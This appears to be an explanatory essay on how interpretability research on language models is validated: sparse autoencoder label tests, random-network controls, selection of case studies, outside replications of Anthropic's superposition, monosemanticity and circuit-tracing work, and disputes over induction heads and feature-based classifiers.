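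For each label, the researchers had another language model list 20 matching words or phrases and put them into sentences. They also searched a large collection of text for anything else that activated the neuron. The neurons fired on 64% of the words that matched their labels. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday. Only 50% of the words that made the neurons fire matched the labels. When the researchers paired labels with random neurons, the combined score for these two measures fell from 0.56 to zero, so the labels did contain real information.

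The original scores had missed these errors because they used only ten passages per neuron, five that activated it most and five random ones. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but be labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, five random passages will include it only about 0.5% of the time. Otherwise, the faulty label can get a perfect score. Among the 300 labels, the original scores were almost unrelated to accuracy in the new test.

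Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used these neurons as their labels implied. In one kind of test, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" while the researchers replace the activation of a "years" neuron with its value from a prompt about another year. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change. They found no evidence that the model used the neurons in this way.

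The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero as firing. It also examined single neurons, which many researchers had turned away from in favor of sparse autoencoders because they expected neurons to be hard to label.

Bricken and colleagues, who published a month later, had tried to avoid the problem with top examples. Their co-author Adam Jermyn rated the interpretability of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples covered the whole range of activations, divided into intervals, and he rated each of the 412 intervals separately. The team considered a rating above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning that Jermyn couldn't guess what the typical neuron represented. The explanations fit the intervals of weaker activation less well.

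The team also had Claude use each label to pick out the output words that a feature makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, when guessing would score 50%. The study relied on one rater from the team instead of an independent panel, but the blinding, the random sample and the comparison with neurons make it better evidence than a page of top examples.

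Templeton and colleagues measured the specificity of four Claude 3 Sonnet features by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each. Opus rated all the strong activations as highly consistent with the features' labels, but weak ones often fitted less well. The researchers checked a number of the ratings by hand. Sensitivity was harder to measure because they had no unbiased way to collect text about an abstract concept. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate feature fires on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. This is some evidence of sensitivity, but a feature that missed most mentions of the bridge could also pass the check.

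Other evidence supports the Golden Gate feature's label. When the researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows the feature can affect the output as the label suggests, though at a strength the model never reaches on its own.

### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

A feature could have a good label and still reflect nothing that the model learned, because some of the structure in language will pass through any network that processes text. Researchers need a null control to separate that structure from what the model learned.

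As a control, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their one-layer model in 2023 and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". The rest responded to seemingly arbitrary bits of text, and the team could not find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure than the text alone would produce. They also put the shuffled model's features online so that readers could check.

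Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a broader version of this control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used open-weight models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the finished model, on the same model before training, and on versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers. As a further control, they fed the finished model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent meaning.

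A language model labeled 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. The same model then received passages with certain tokens marked and used only the label to judge whether the marks were in the right places. In the largest model tested, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier findings in small models.

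The paper drew attention online, where some people compared it to a well-known brain-imaging study that had detected "activity" in a dead salmon. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several commenters argued that the scoring was at fault. Features that fire on a single token are the easiest to label and predict, and random networks have many of them. One commenter pointed out that all three random-network features they found in the paper's appendix were of this type, and that Anthropic had run a random-weights control two years earlier. The commenter still called the paper a valid contribution.

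Heap and colleagues' own data support this explanation. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In random networks, features tended to activate on only one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas. The researchers say they are not claiming that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. Their original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The version at ICLR in 2026 has the newer title, which is about the metrics' failure.

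So a high average label score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. A better test may be whether the same features recur when the autoencoder is retrained. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high label scores for an untrained copy of GPT-2, but its features did not recur when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random starting point. Features that do recur are therefore more likely to reflect what the model learned, though outsiders who retrain autoencoders on trained models find that many features don't recur there either.

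Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They first trained four types of autoencoder on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, the autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. But three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without recovering most of the features that generated them.

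Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for Google's Gemma 2 2B the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with handicapped ones. In the mildest handicap, each feature's direction could move during training but had to stay close to its random starting point. They compared the two on four common tests:

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Closest handicapped version |
|---|---|---|
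| Share of variation in the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy in predicting a feature's activity from its label (chance is 0.50) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of the single best feature in detecting a property such as sentiment (chance is 0.50) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the editing test, for example, researchers change features so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

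The features under the mild handicap were only partly random, so the results are less damaging to sparse autoencoders than they look. Each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. That leaves room for a learned component of up to 0.6, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A handicapped feature could therefore move much closer to a real one than a random direction would typically be. The part of the autoencoder that determines when each feature fires was also free to learn.

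The stricter handicaps did lower performance. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the explained variation fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. When they instead fixed the part that decides when features fire, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. In the test of the single best feature, however, completely random directions matched the ordinary autoencoder at one setting. The researchers suggest that among tens of thousands of features, a few will track sentiment or any other property by luck.

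Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of the tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders, and that seems right. On some of the tests, a largely random dictionary scores nearly as well as a trained one, so passing them is weak evidence for a feature. The trained features may still be better, but settling that would take a more demanding test. Whether autoencoders beat simpler methods at practical tasks is a separate question.

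Other researchers have begun to run this control on their own findings. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an autoencoder to detect how further training on example answers changes a model. The researchers detected the change just as well with a random dictionary, so they kept the finding but did not call it evidence about autoencoder features. This made the result less striking, but it also showed that others can use the method without training an autoencoder.

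Trained features sometimes beat random baselines. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of how language models predict the outcomes of clinical trials, found autoencoder features more interpretable than either ordinary neurons or a random dictionary. That dictionary was completely untrained, which made it a weaker baseline than the mildly handicapped autoencoders. Whether trained features do better seems to depend a good deal on how random the baseline is and what the test measures.

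### How researchers choose case studies

Researchers also choose which features and prompts to write about, and no browser can undo that selection. To judge whether a case study is typical, readers need to know how the researchers found it and how many other cases they tried.

Bricken and colleagues studied four features in detail, for Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and a code for storing data as text, and acknowledged that these were "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". A simple program can recognise all four kinds of text, so the team could check millions of tokens automatically, which it could not have done for a feature about fantasy games. The choice allowed more rigorous tests, but it made the features less representative. The team then used Jermyn's blind ratings to assess the typical feature.

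Templeton and colleagues also warn that their four main examples don't represent the whole dictionary. They compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly easier to explain on average. But the Golden Gate Bridge feature is more memorable than that comparison, and a reader who skips to the pictures could easily take it for typical.

Attribution graphs are harder to sample in this way, because each one describes a single prompt and takes considerable work to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues disclosed a success rate of about a quarter. At that rate, a paper with ten successful case studies would have left out about 30 failed attempts. The ten successes might still be entirely correct, particularly where the researchers changed features in the real model and got the result they had predicted, but they can't show that the model usually works in such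 an orderly way.

The unsuccessful prompts probably aren't a random subset, because a graph is easier to read when the model takes a few distinct steps, as in the Dallas example, than when hundreds of weak influences combine. If so, published case studies will make models look tidier than they are. Failure could also come from the method, for instance when the replacement model lacks the features a prompt requires. Such a failure is weak evidence about how the model solved the problem.

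Disclosing the success rate was valuable, and most case studies don't report one. But the figure is rough and depends on which prompts the team tried and what it found satisfying. Researchers could improve the measure by borrowing from the feature studies. They could draw prompts at random from a stated collection, decide in advance what counts as a successful explanation, and have someone outside the project rate the graphs. They could also put the failed graphs online next to the successful ones, so critics could look for the kinds of prompt on which the method fails.

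## Replications by outside researchers

Readers can't tell from the examples in a browser, however many it shows, whether a result depends on one team's code or one particular network. To find out, someone else has to repeat the work. Outsiders can rerun the code, rebuild the method and try it on another model, or test a claim about one model by examining that same model. They have replicated parts of three well-known Anthropic publications, from 2022, 2023 and 2025. They could check almost everything in the 2022 publication. For the 2025 publication, they could check the method but not the most famous results.

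### Toy Models of Superposition

Nelson Elhage and colleagues wrote *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) to find out when a network stores more features than it has room for. They trained tiny networks on artificial data, so they knew the true features in advance. Each network squeezes a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

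Here $W$ is a table of learned weights, $b$ is a constant offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When features were rarely active, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions, which caused some interference. As the researchers varied how rare and how important the features were, the networks switched abruptly between not representing a feature, giving it its own dimension, and having it share dimensions with other features.

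The experiments in "Toy Models of Superposition" don't require a large model. The paper includes a notebook that regenerates some of the main diagrams, but the first people to repeat the work wrote their own code from the description in an early draft, so a bug in Anthropic's code can't explain why their results matched the paper's.

Their reports appear inside the article, in a comments section inspired partly by Distill's 2019 discussion article. Outside researchers wrote nine comments, one of them jointly with an author of the paper, and six of the nine report replicating at least some of the results. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI called the results "surprisingly easy to replicate". Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, repeated two parts of the paper and got identical findings. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced every plot he tried, but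 found that the abrupt switches looked quite different when the network used an activation function other than ReLU.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind found a solution the authors had missed when he worked out the exact mathematics of the smallest case, in which a network stores two features in a single number. One known solution gives the features opposite weights, 1 and −1. If their values are 0.8 and 0, the network recovers both exactly, but if they are 0.8 and 0.6, they partly cancel and it returns 0.2 and 0. McGrath's solution sets both weights to about 0.71 and returns the average of the two values for each feature, so 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.7 and 0.7. Averaging works better when both features are important and usually active. The authors replied that they hadn't realised this could happen unless the features were correlated.

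People could also replicate the paper without an invitation. *Toy Models of Superposition - Code Companion* (2024) began with one reader who came across the paper in the autumn of 2023 and started recreating plots out of interest. The following spring, the reader decided to replicate every plot.

All this makes it very likely that the toy networks behave as described, but not that language models do the same. The authors were much less sure that their findings about geometry and learning would carry over. In another comment, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at the start-up Conjecture reported that a sparse autoencoder trained on artificial data recovered features almost identical to the true ones, but that their first attempts on a small language model were inconclusive.

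In his comment, Neel Nanda tested one of the paper's assumptions on a less artificial network. Other researchers had trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that a linear probe couldn't read the state of the board from its activations. This was evidence against the idea that features are directions in activation space. Olah suggested that the model might represent the board in different terms, and Nanda found that it did. The model recorded whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than its color, and a linear probe could read this from the activations. Olah's prediction could easily have failed, because it went against the evidence available at the time.

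The web format let the authors publish replications next to the original claims and add later ones as they arrived. But outside researchers could replicate the work because the experiments were small and needed nothing that only Anthropic had.

### Towards Monosemanticity

The 2023 paper applied sparse autoencoders to a real but very small language model. Bricken and colleagues published browsers for their features, a full description of the training and an appendix of practical advice. They didn't release the language model or their training code, so outsiders could test the method but not rerun the original experiment.

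Nanda, again by invitation, trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model whose weights were public. His summary, which appears inside the paper, begins, "The core results of this paper seem to replicate." He examined a small, informal sample of eight features, leaving out the very rare ones, and six seemed interpretable. He also found that about 4% of the features depended mostly on a single neuron, while about 92% drew on many neurons. This supports the paper's central argument that neurons are often the wrong units to study. Nanda released two trained autoencoders, a tutorial and some training code that he described as very rough, so anyone who wanted to try the method could do more with his replication than with the original.

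About 60% of Nanda's features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, compared with around 7% in Anthropic's main dictionary. These rare features had nearly the same encoder weights, the numbers an autoencoder multiplies by the model's activations to compute how strongly a feature fires. Almost all of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their average, and on one input 95% of them fired together. Nearly the same direction appeared when Nanda trained a second autoencoder from a different random start. He took this as a sign of something real in the language model, but couldn't work out what it meant. He then forced a new autoencoder to avoid that direction, and its rare features clustered around another one.

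Anthropic offered an explanation in its February 2024 *Circuits Updates*. The rare features put nearly all their encoder weight on a small number of neurons that are weakly active on all kinds of text. The autoencoder first subtracts a fixed offset from each activation, so these neurons supply almost the same input every time. If 50 of them each supply −0.1, a feature that gives each one a weight of 0.2 adds $50 \times 0.2 \times (-0.1) = -1$ to its score on every input, which keeps it from firing. Training penalises activity, so it pushes features that represent nothing useful to stop firing, and they all do so in the same way. That would explain why they look alike. It would also explain why the direction recurred in a second autoencoder, because the weakly active neurons belong to the language model.

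Nanda's observation was correct, but the shared direction was probably a by-product of training rather than a hidden concept. A commenter on his forum post had already guessed that the features were dying under the penalty, but couldn't explain why they pointed the same way. Anthropic published its explanation as a short note, with the usual request to treat it like remarks at a lab meeting, though the team confirmed some of its implications on larger models. The problem mattered in practice because such features took up most of the capacity of very wide autoencoders.

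Huben, Cunningham and colleagues had reached similar results without copying the paper, in a preprint posted a few weeks earlier. They used open-weight Pythia models with 6 or 24 layers, while Anthropic's model had one, and they studied the running total that each layer adds to instead of the neurons. They trained on about 10 million tokens, compared with Anthropic's 8 billion samples. Both teams found features easier to interpret than neurons. Agreement between such different experiments is better evidence for the method than a close copy would be, because a quirk of one setup is unlikely to recur in the other.

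Both projects built on the Conjecture team's early report, and Sharkey co-wrote the Huben and Cunningham paper. Because the original code was proprietary, Cunningham's group had first rebuilt Conjecture's experiment on artificial data and published the new code. Trenton Bricken replicated the same experiment at Anthropic. The two teams also judged their features partly by automatic labels, so their agreement doesn't remove the doubts that later tests on untrained networks raised about such labels.

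### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method behind the Dallas graph. The method uses a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input, using a small number of active features. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to every later layer as well as its own. To help others replicate the work, the researchers published advice on training, the procedure for removing weak links from a graph, and the code for their interactive viewer. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model, but released neither model.

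At first, outsiders had no public code for computing their own graphs. The open library circuit-tracer provided it two months later. According to Anthropic, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, built the web version.

Hanna and colleagues used the library to repeat two of the experiments on Gemma 2 2B. In the Dallas example, they found Texas features partway through the graph, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original strength. This lowered the probability of "Austin" from 44% to 9% and made "Sacramento" the top answer, at 30%. In the other experiment, they gave the model a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan's sport. The model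 normally continued in Spanish, but when they suppressed the features for Spanish, it continued in English and still wrote about basketball. Both experiments show that the features can control the answer, but the researchers pushed the features well beyond their ordinary values and chose which layers to alter.

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published a broader check, the joint report *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. By then EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had released its own library for attribution graphs, and Goodfire had built another for internal use. The contributors concluded that these efforts had reproduced many of the original findings. In Gemma they saw both the route through Texas and a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin, as Anthropic had in Claude. They also confirmed on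 GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B that cross-layer transcoders generally outperform single-layer ones.

The mechanisms in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To find a rhyme for "bent", for example, models seemed to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with dedicated rhyme features. The contributors couldn't tell whether the models work that way or the transcoder had split one feature into several. In many graphs, the features left too much unexplained for anyone to trace the important steps.

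The groups also disagreed about how much shuffling the training data matters. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders were significantly worse without shuffling, though they suspected that a partial shuffle might work as well as a full one. The joint report found that skipping the shuffle made training less stable but had little effect on the final result. This matters to groups with small budgets because full shuffling requires storing the activations, and a billion tokens' worth takes more than 130 terabytes even for a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

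The most serious limitation concerns arithmetic. Earlier research found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs for the same task show what look like entries in a lookup table, one for each combination of inputs. A transcoder can give the right output on every prompt and still break up a pattern that the model uses as a whole. If that is happening here, a graph could pass many checks on single prompts and still misdescribe the model's general method.

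Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a more demanding test, using a task researchers already had an explanation for. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 has to continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna and two colleagues traced this ability to neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on GPT-2, computed a graph for that one sentence, and tested the most influential features on about 100 starting years.

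The method did find relevant features without the laborious experiments of the earlier study, and some clearly favoured larger numbers. But they gave a messier picture than the neurons had:

- One of the most influential features promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 90.
- Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 11.
- A third favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.
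- A fourth promoted even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use here.

For several features, the text that activated them most suggested a different role than their measured effect on the answer did. Goodfire picked the displayed features by hand, and notes that choosing them from many prompts instead of one might have given a cleaner result. The measure of each feature's effect was also designed for ordinary networks and may not suit transcoders. The comparison is still valuable because Goodfire had an earlier result to compare with, and such results rarely exist for commercial models.

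In 2026 Arora and colleagues tested whether the learned features were needed. They found groups of ordinary Llama neurons that resemble the steps in the Dallas graph, and showed that changing a single neuron was enough to turn the top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. They point out that Anthropic had compared its transcoders only with a crude version of the neuron approach, which ignored weakly active neurons. This replication supports the claim about intermediate steps but weakens the case for the expensive transcoders that first revealed them. Ameisen and colleagues had partly anticipated the result, writing that graphs made from raw neurons would probably yield plenty of insights.

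The least successful replication concerns poetry. Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, with features for possible rhyming words active at the line break, before it writes the next line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes a search for the same planning in open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Altering features produced a curve with the same shape as Anthropic's, but no test recovered the planned words at the line break. The conclusion also depended on the method used to find features. One search found features tied to producing the word, while tracing influence through the network found features that looked like planning.

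Small models may not plan in this way, so the failure doesn't refute the claim about Claude. But some of the difficulty came from how Anthropic had presented the original. It gave no numbers for how strongly the researchers had altered the features or how likely each word was beforehand, and its interactive charts didn't include the underlying data, so the replicators had to infer the settings from the results. A printed paper can omit the same details, but here a plain table would have been more useful to replicators than an interactive chart.

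### What each kind of check requires

| What the outsider checks | Access | Computing power and engineering |
|---|---|---|
| The original code | The code, the model and the data | Very little for toy networks, where a notebook is enough |
| The method | A clear description and an open-weight model | From a free online processor, if someone has already trained the features, to thousands of processor-hours |
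| A claim about a closed model | The developer's permission to read and change the model's activations | Possibly more than 100,000 processor-hours to train new features, or far less if the developer shares its own |

The second row covers a wide range because training the features takes most of the computation. Once the features are trained, circuit-tracer can analyse Gemma 2 2B on Google Colab's free processors. Larger models need a processor with up to 40 gigabytes of memory, and the library has worked on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Neuronpedia's users need no equipment or programming, and by August 2025 they had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the site.

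Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours, or nearly nine days, on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia processor. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, training would take about 3,844 hours, or more than five months, assuming 5 million features and 3 billion tokens of training data. The largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and used about 16 billion tokens. If Haiku is the same size as the larger Gemma, training that set would take 32 times as much computation, or about 120,000 hours. The true figure could be quite different, because Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's size.

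Engineering is also a barrier. The features for a large model don't fit on one processor, so researchers have to divide them among many and keep the connections between machines from slowing the work. Bricken and colleagues foresaw this in 2023, when they calculated that an autoencoder with 100 features for each of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters. They suggested that training one could cost more than training the model it was meant to explain. They took some encouragement from this, because large AI companies are good at such problems. But the research was moving towards work that people outside those companies couldn't afford to repeat.

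But money alone wouldn't let an outsider check a claim about Claude, because customers see only the model's text, which many different internal processes could produce. As the poetry case shows, replicating the work on an open model doesn't settle whether the claim is true either, because a mismatch might come from the model, the features or the settings.

A developer could narrow this gap without publishing its best model. It might let selected outsiders run experiments on its computers, or agree in advance to run tests they design. It could also release the smaller models it uses for research. Anthropic's 18-layer model would presumably have been less commercially sensitive than Claude, and outsiders could have used it to rerun some of the examples in *Circuit Tracing* exactly.

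### Who carries out the replications

Many of the replicators already knew the original team. Anthropic's team invited comments on the 2022 and 2023 papers from people with whom they had discussed early results. Nanda co-wrote the team's first long paper in 2021. Others joined the team later. Adam Jermyn commented on *Toy Models of Superposition* as an independent researcher, and a year later he co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity* and rated features for it. Hoagy Cunningham, who worked on the competing preprint in 2023, co-wrote *Circuit Tracing* in 2025.

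The joint report of August 2025 has 18 authors. Four had co-written *Circuit Tracing*, two had built circuit-tracer as Anthropic Fellows, and three more, including Nanda and McGrath, had reviewed an early version of the work. The other nine had no such connection. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) of Neuronpedia thanks Anthropic for spending significant time helping other organisations understand and properly implement the method. He adds that four teams split the testing of eleven types of transcoder, which would have been slow for any one team.

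These ties weaken some kinds of evidence more than others. A friend who writes new code can still expose a bug, and McGrath's comment shows that an invited reader can find a real gap. Help from the original team also prevents failures caused only by misread instructions. However, people who share a team's assumptions may find the same labels convincing, and someone whose replication fails may keep asking for advice until it works. Authors who invite comments also don't have to publish failed replications. Nobody has published a count of failed attempts, so the successes can't show how often such results replicate.

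The two findings that fit Anthropic's account of Claude least well came from outside this circle. Arora and colleagues work at Stanford and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory. The poetry study relied on open models and publicly available transcoders. Two cases are too few to show that working outside the circle makes replicators more critical, and both studies benefited from tools that Anthropic or its partners had helped make public.

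Academic groups are starting to build the expensive parts themselves. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders and computing graphs from them. Its acknowledgments list German public funding, computing resources provided partly by the governments of Ontario and Canada, and grants from Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, which helped pay for the Distill prize in 2017. These researchers don't depend on an AI company for their tools, though part of their funding comes from charitable money that has supported the field since its early days.

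## Challenges to published findings

A result can replicate even if its original interpretation is wrong. Outside researchers readily found induction heads, the pattern-copying components that Anthropic had described, in other language models. But it took nearly three years for anyone to show that large models probably don't rely on them much to learn a task from examples in a prompt. The problem came from how the researchers had measured learning and from a comparison that nobody had yet made, rather than from any known error in the original experiments.

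Peer-reviewed papers are also challenged. Of the six disputes below, three concern claims first published on Anthropic's research site, and three concern claims in papers accepted at major conferences.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

Attention heads are parts of a language model that pick out earlier tokens and pass on information from them. An induction head is an attention head that picks out the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (March 2022) that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to do better on later text without changing its weights.

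Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models over the course of training. In a short window early on, induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Knocking out (ablating) induction heads in small models made in-context learning much worse. The researchers ran more than 50,000 ablations, but none on large models, because ablations take a lot of compute. For large models, the evidence was correlational. They describe the evidence as "preliminary and indirect" in the abstract, and in a table near the top they grade the evidence for the claim about large models as "Medium, Correlational".

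Two outside researchers contributed replications to the article. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced an induction head's attention with a simple hand-written rule and recovered about 65% of the performance lost when the head was removed. Tom Lieberum, a master's student, found likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Both replications support the claim that induction heads exist and copy patterns, but neither tests whether they account for most in-context learning in large models.

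The dispute turns largely on what counts as in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues used the score

$$L_{500} - L_{50}$$

where $L_n$ is the model's average prediction error (its loss) on the $n$th token of a text. The more the model benefits from context, the further this falls below zero. Most researchers mean something else by the term, namely few-shot learning, in which a model sees several worked examples of a task and then has to complete a new one. Olsson and colleagues discussed both meanings and chose theirs because it was more general.

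Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested few-shot learning in 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which other researchers had identified in 2023 and which seem to carry a compact description of the task. To find function vector heads, they gave a model ten examples with shuffled answers, so that it couldn't learn the task from them. They then replaced one head's output with its average from prompts with correct answers. If the right answer became more likely, the head was carrying information about the task.

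Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models Yin and Steinhardt studied, the top 2% of heads on one measure did not overlap with the top 2% on the other. But heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other, which had misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, much as others had found. When they spared the induction heads that were also strong function vector heads, accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell about as much as it did when they removed random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

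The results were reversed on the 2022 measure, the difference between early and late tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function vector heads did, though the gap shrank in larger models. The original finding therefore partly holds for the quantity that Olsson and colleagues measured, but it doesn't extend to what most readers understood by in-context learning.

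Induction heads may also matter during training. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads began as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one, but they haven't tested what happens if induction heads never form.

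A defender of the 2022 paper could reply that Olsson and colleagues never limited induction to literal copying. They expected large models to use a looser version that matches similar items, as when a head translates a sentence word by word. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes heads that copy whole concepts instead of single tokens, and cites other work that regards function vector heads as performing induction over abstract variables. On that reading, some of the broad idea survives, but it looks doubtful that the heads that copy literal text in large models also do the abstract work, as the 2022 paper more specifically claimed. Few-shot learning may not have a single mechanism anyway. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes research that splits it into recognising which answers are possible and learning which answer goes with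 which input.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Anthropic's early papers on sparse autoencoders were mainly about whether features make sense to people. Many researchers hoped that features would also be useful, for instance to detect dangerous requests or change a model's behaviour. Their usefulness depends on how they compare with other methods, the obvious one being a linear probe trained directly on the model's activations with labelled examples.

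In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported a small advantage for features over ordinary probes in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to recognise prompts about biological weapons and scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A classifier built on features scored 0.96 on prompts translated into other languages and encodings, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary probe, but the probe did slightly better on prompts written by people. The researchers called ordinary probes a strong baseline and published the note with their team's usual caveat that readers should treat it like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

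Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for the same advantage in 113 datasets, mainly using Google's open Gemma 2 9B model. The tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar. For each task, they chose the method that did best on one part of the data and scored it on another part, as someone with a practical problem might. If features are useful, adding them to the available methods should improve the results. Features were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance went down slightly. Features also didn't help when training data was scarce or unbalanced, and they did no better than ordinary probes when some labels were wrong.

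Features evidently don't always generalise across languages, which bears directly on Anthropic's result. A feature for the phrase "living room" separated English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Anthropic used different models and trained its autoencoders on extra biology text, so both results may be right.

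Kantamneni and colleagues also think features could gain a misleading advantage when they draw on the whole text and the ordinary probe doesn't. Their classifiers at first used only the last token of each text, and features beat the ordinary probe on 2.2% of datasets. Anthropic had instead taken each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. When the researchers did the same, features won on 19.6% of datasets. They then let ordinary probes use the whole text too, by learning which tokens to weigh most, and the figure fell to 8.7%. They had no access to Anthropic's dataset, so they couldn't tell whether it was one of those where features still won.

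Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in autoencoders, reached a similar conclusion. In a 2025 forum post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe training classifiers to detect harmful requests and testing them on new kinds of request, including unfamiliar "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They had expected classifiers that used features to do better on the unfamiliar requests, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. The ordinary probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of about 0.999. Classifiers that used around 20 features fit the training data but did noticeably worse on the new requests. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

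The team acknowledges that the comparison was a little unfair to features. One of the features that best separated the two sets of training prompts responded to question marks, which worked only because all the questions were in the harmless set. Cleaning up the data also helped the ordinary probe, though the team might never have noticed the problem without autoencoders. The team decided to give autoencoder research lower priority but said the method was not useless.

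Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected in a public exchange later copied under the post. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better classifiers than an ordinary probe, so the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts, not whether autoencoders find the right concepts. Another commenter pointed out that a probe on the raw activations has more information, because an autoencoder never reconstructs the activations exactly.

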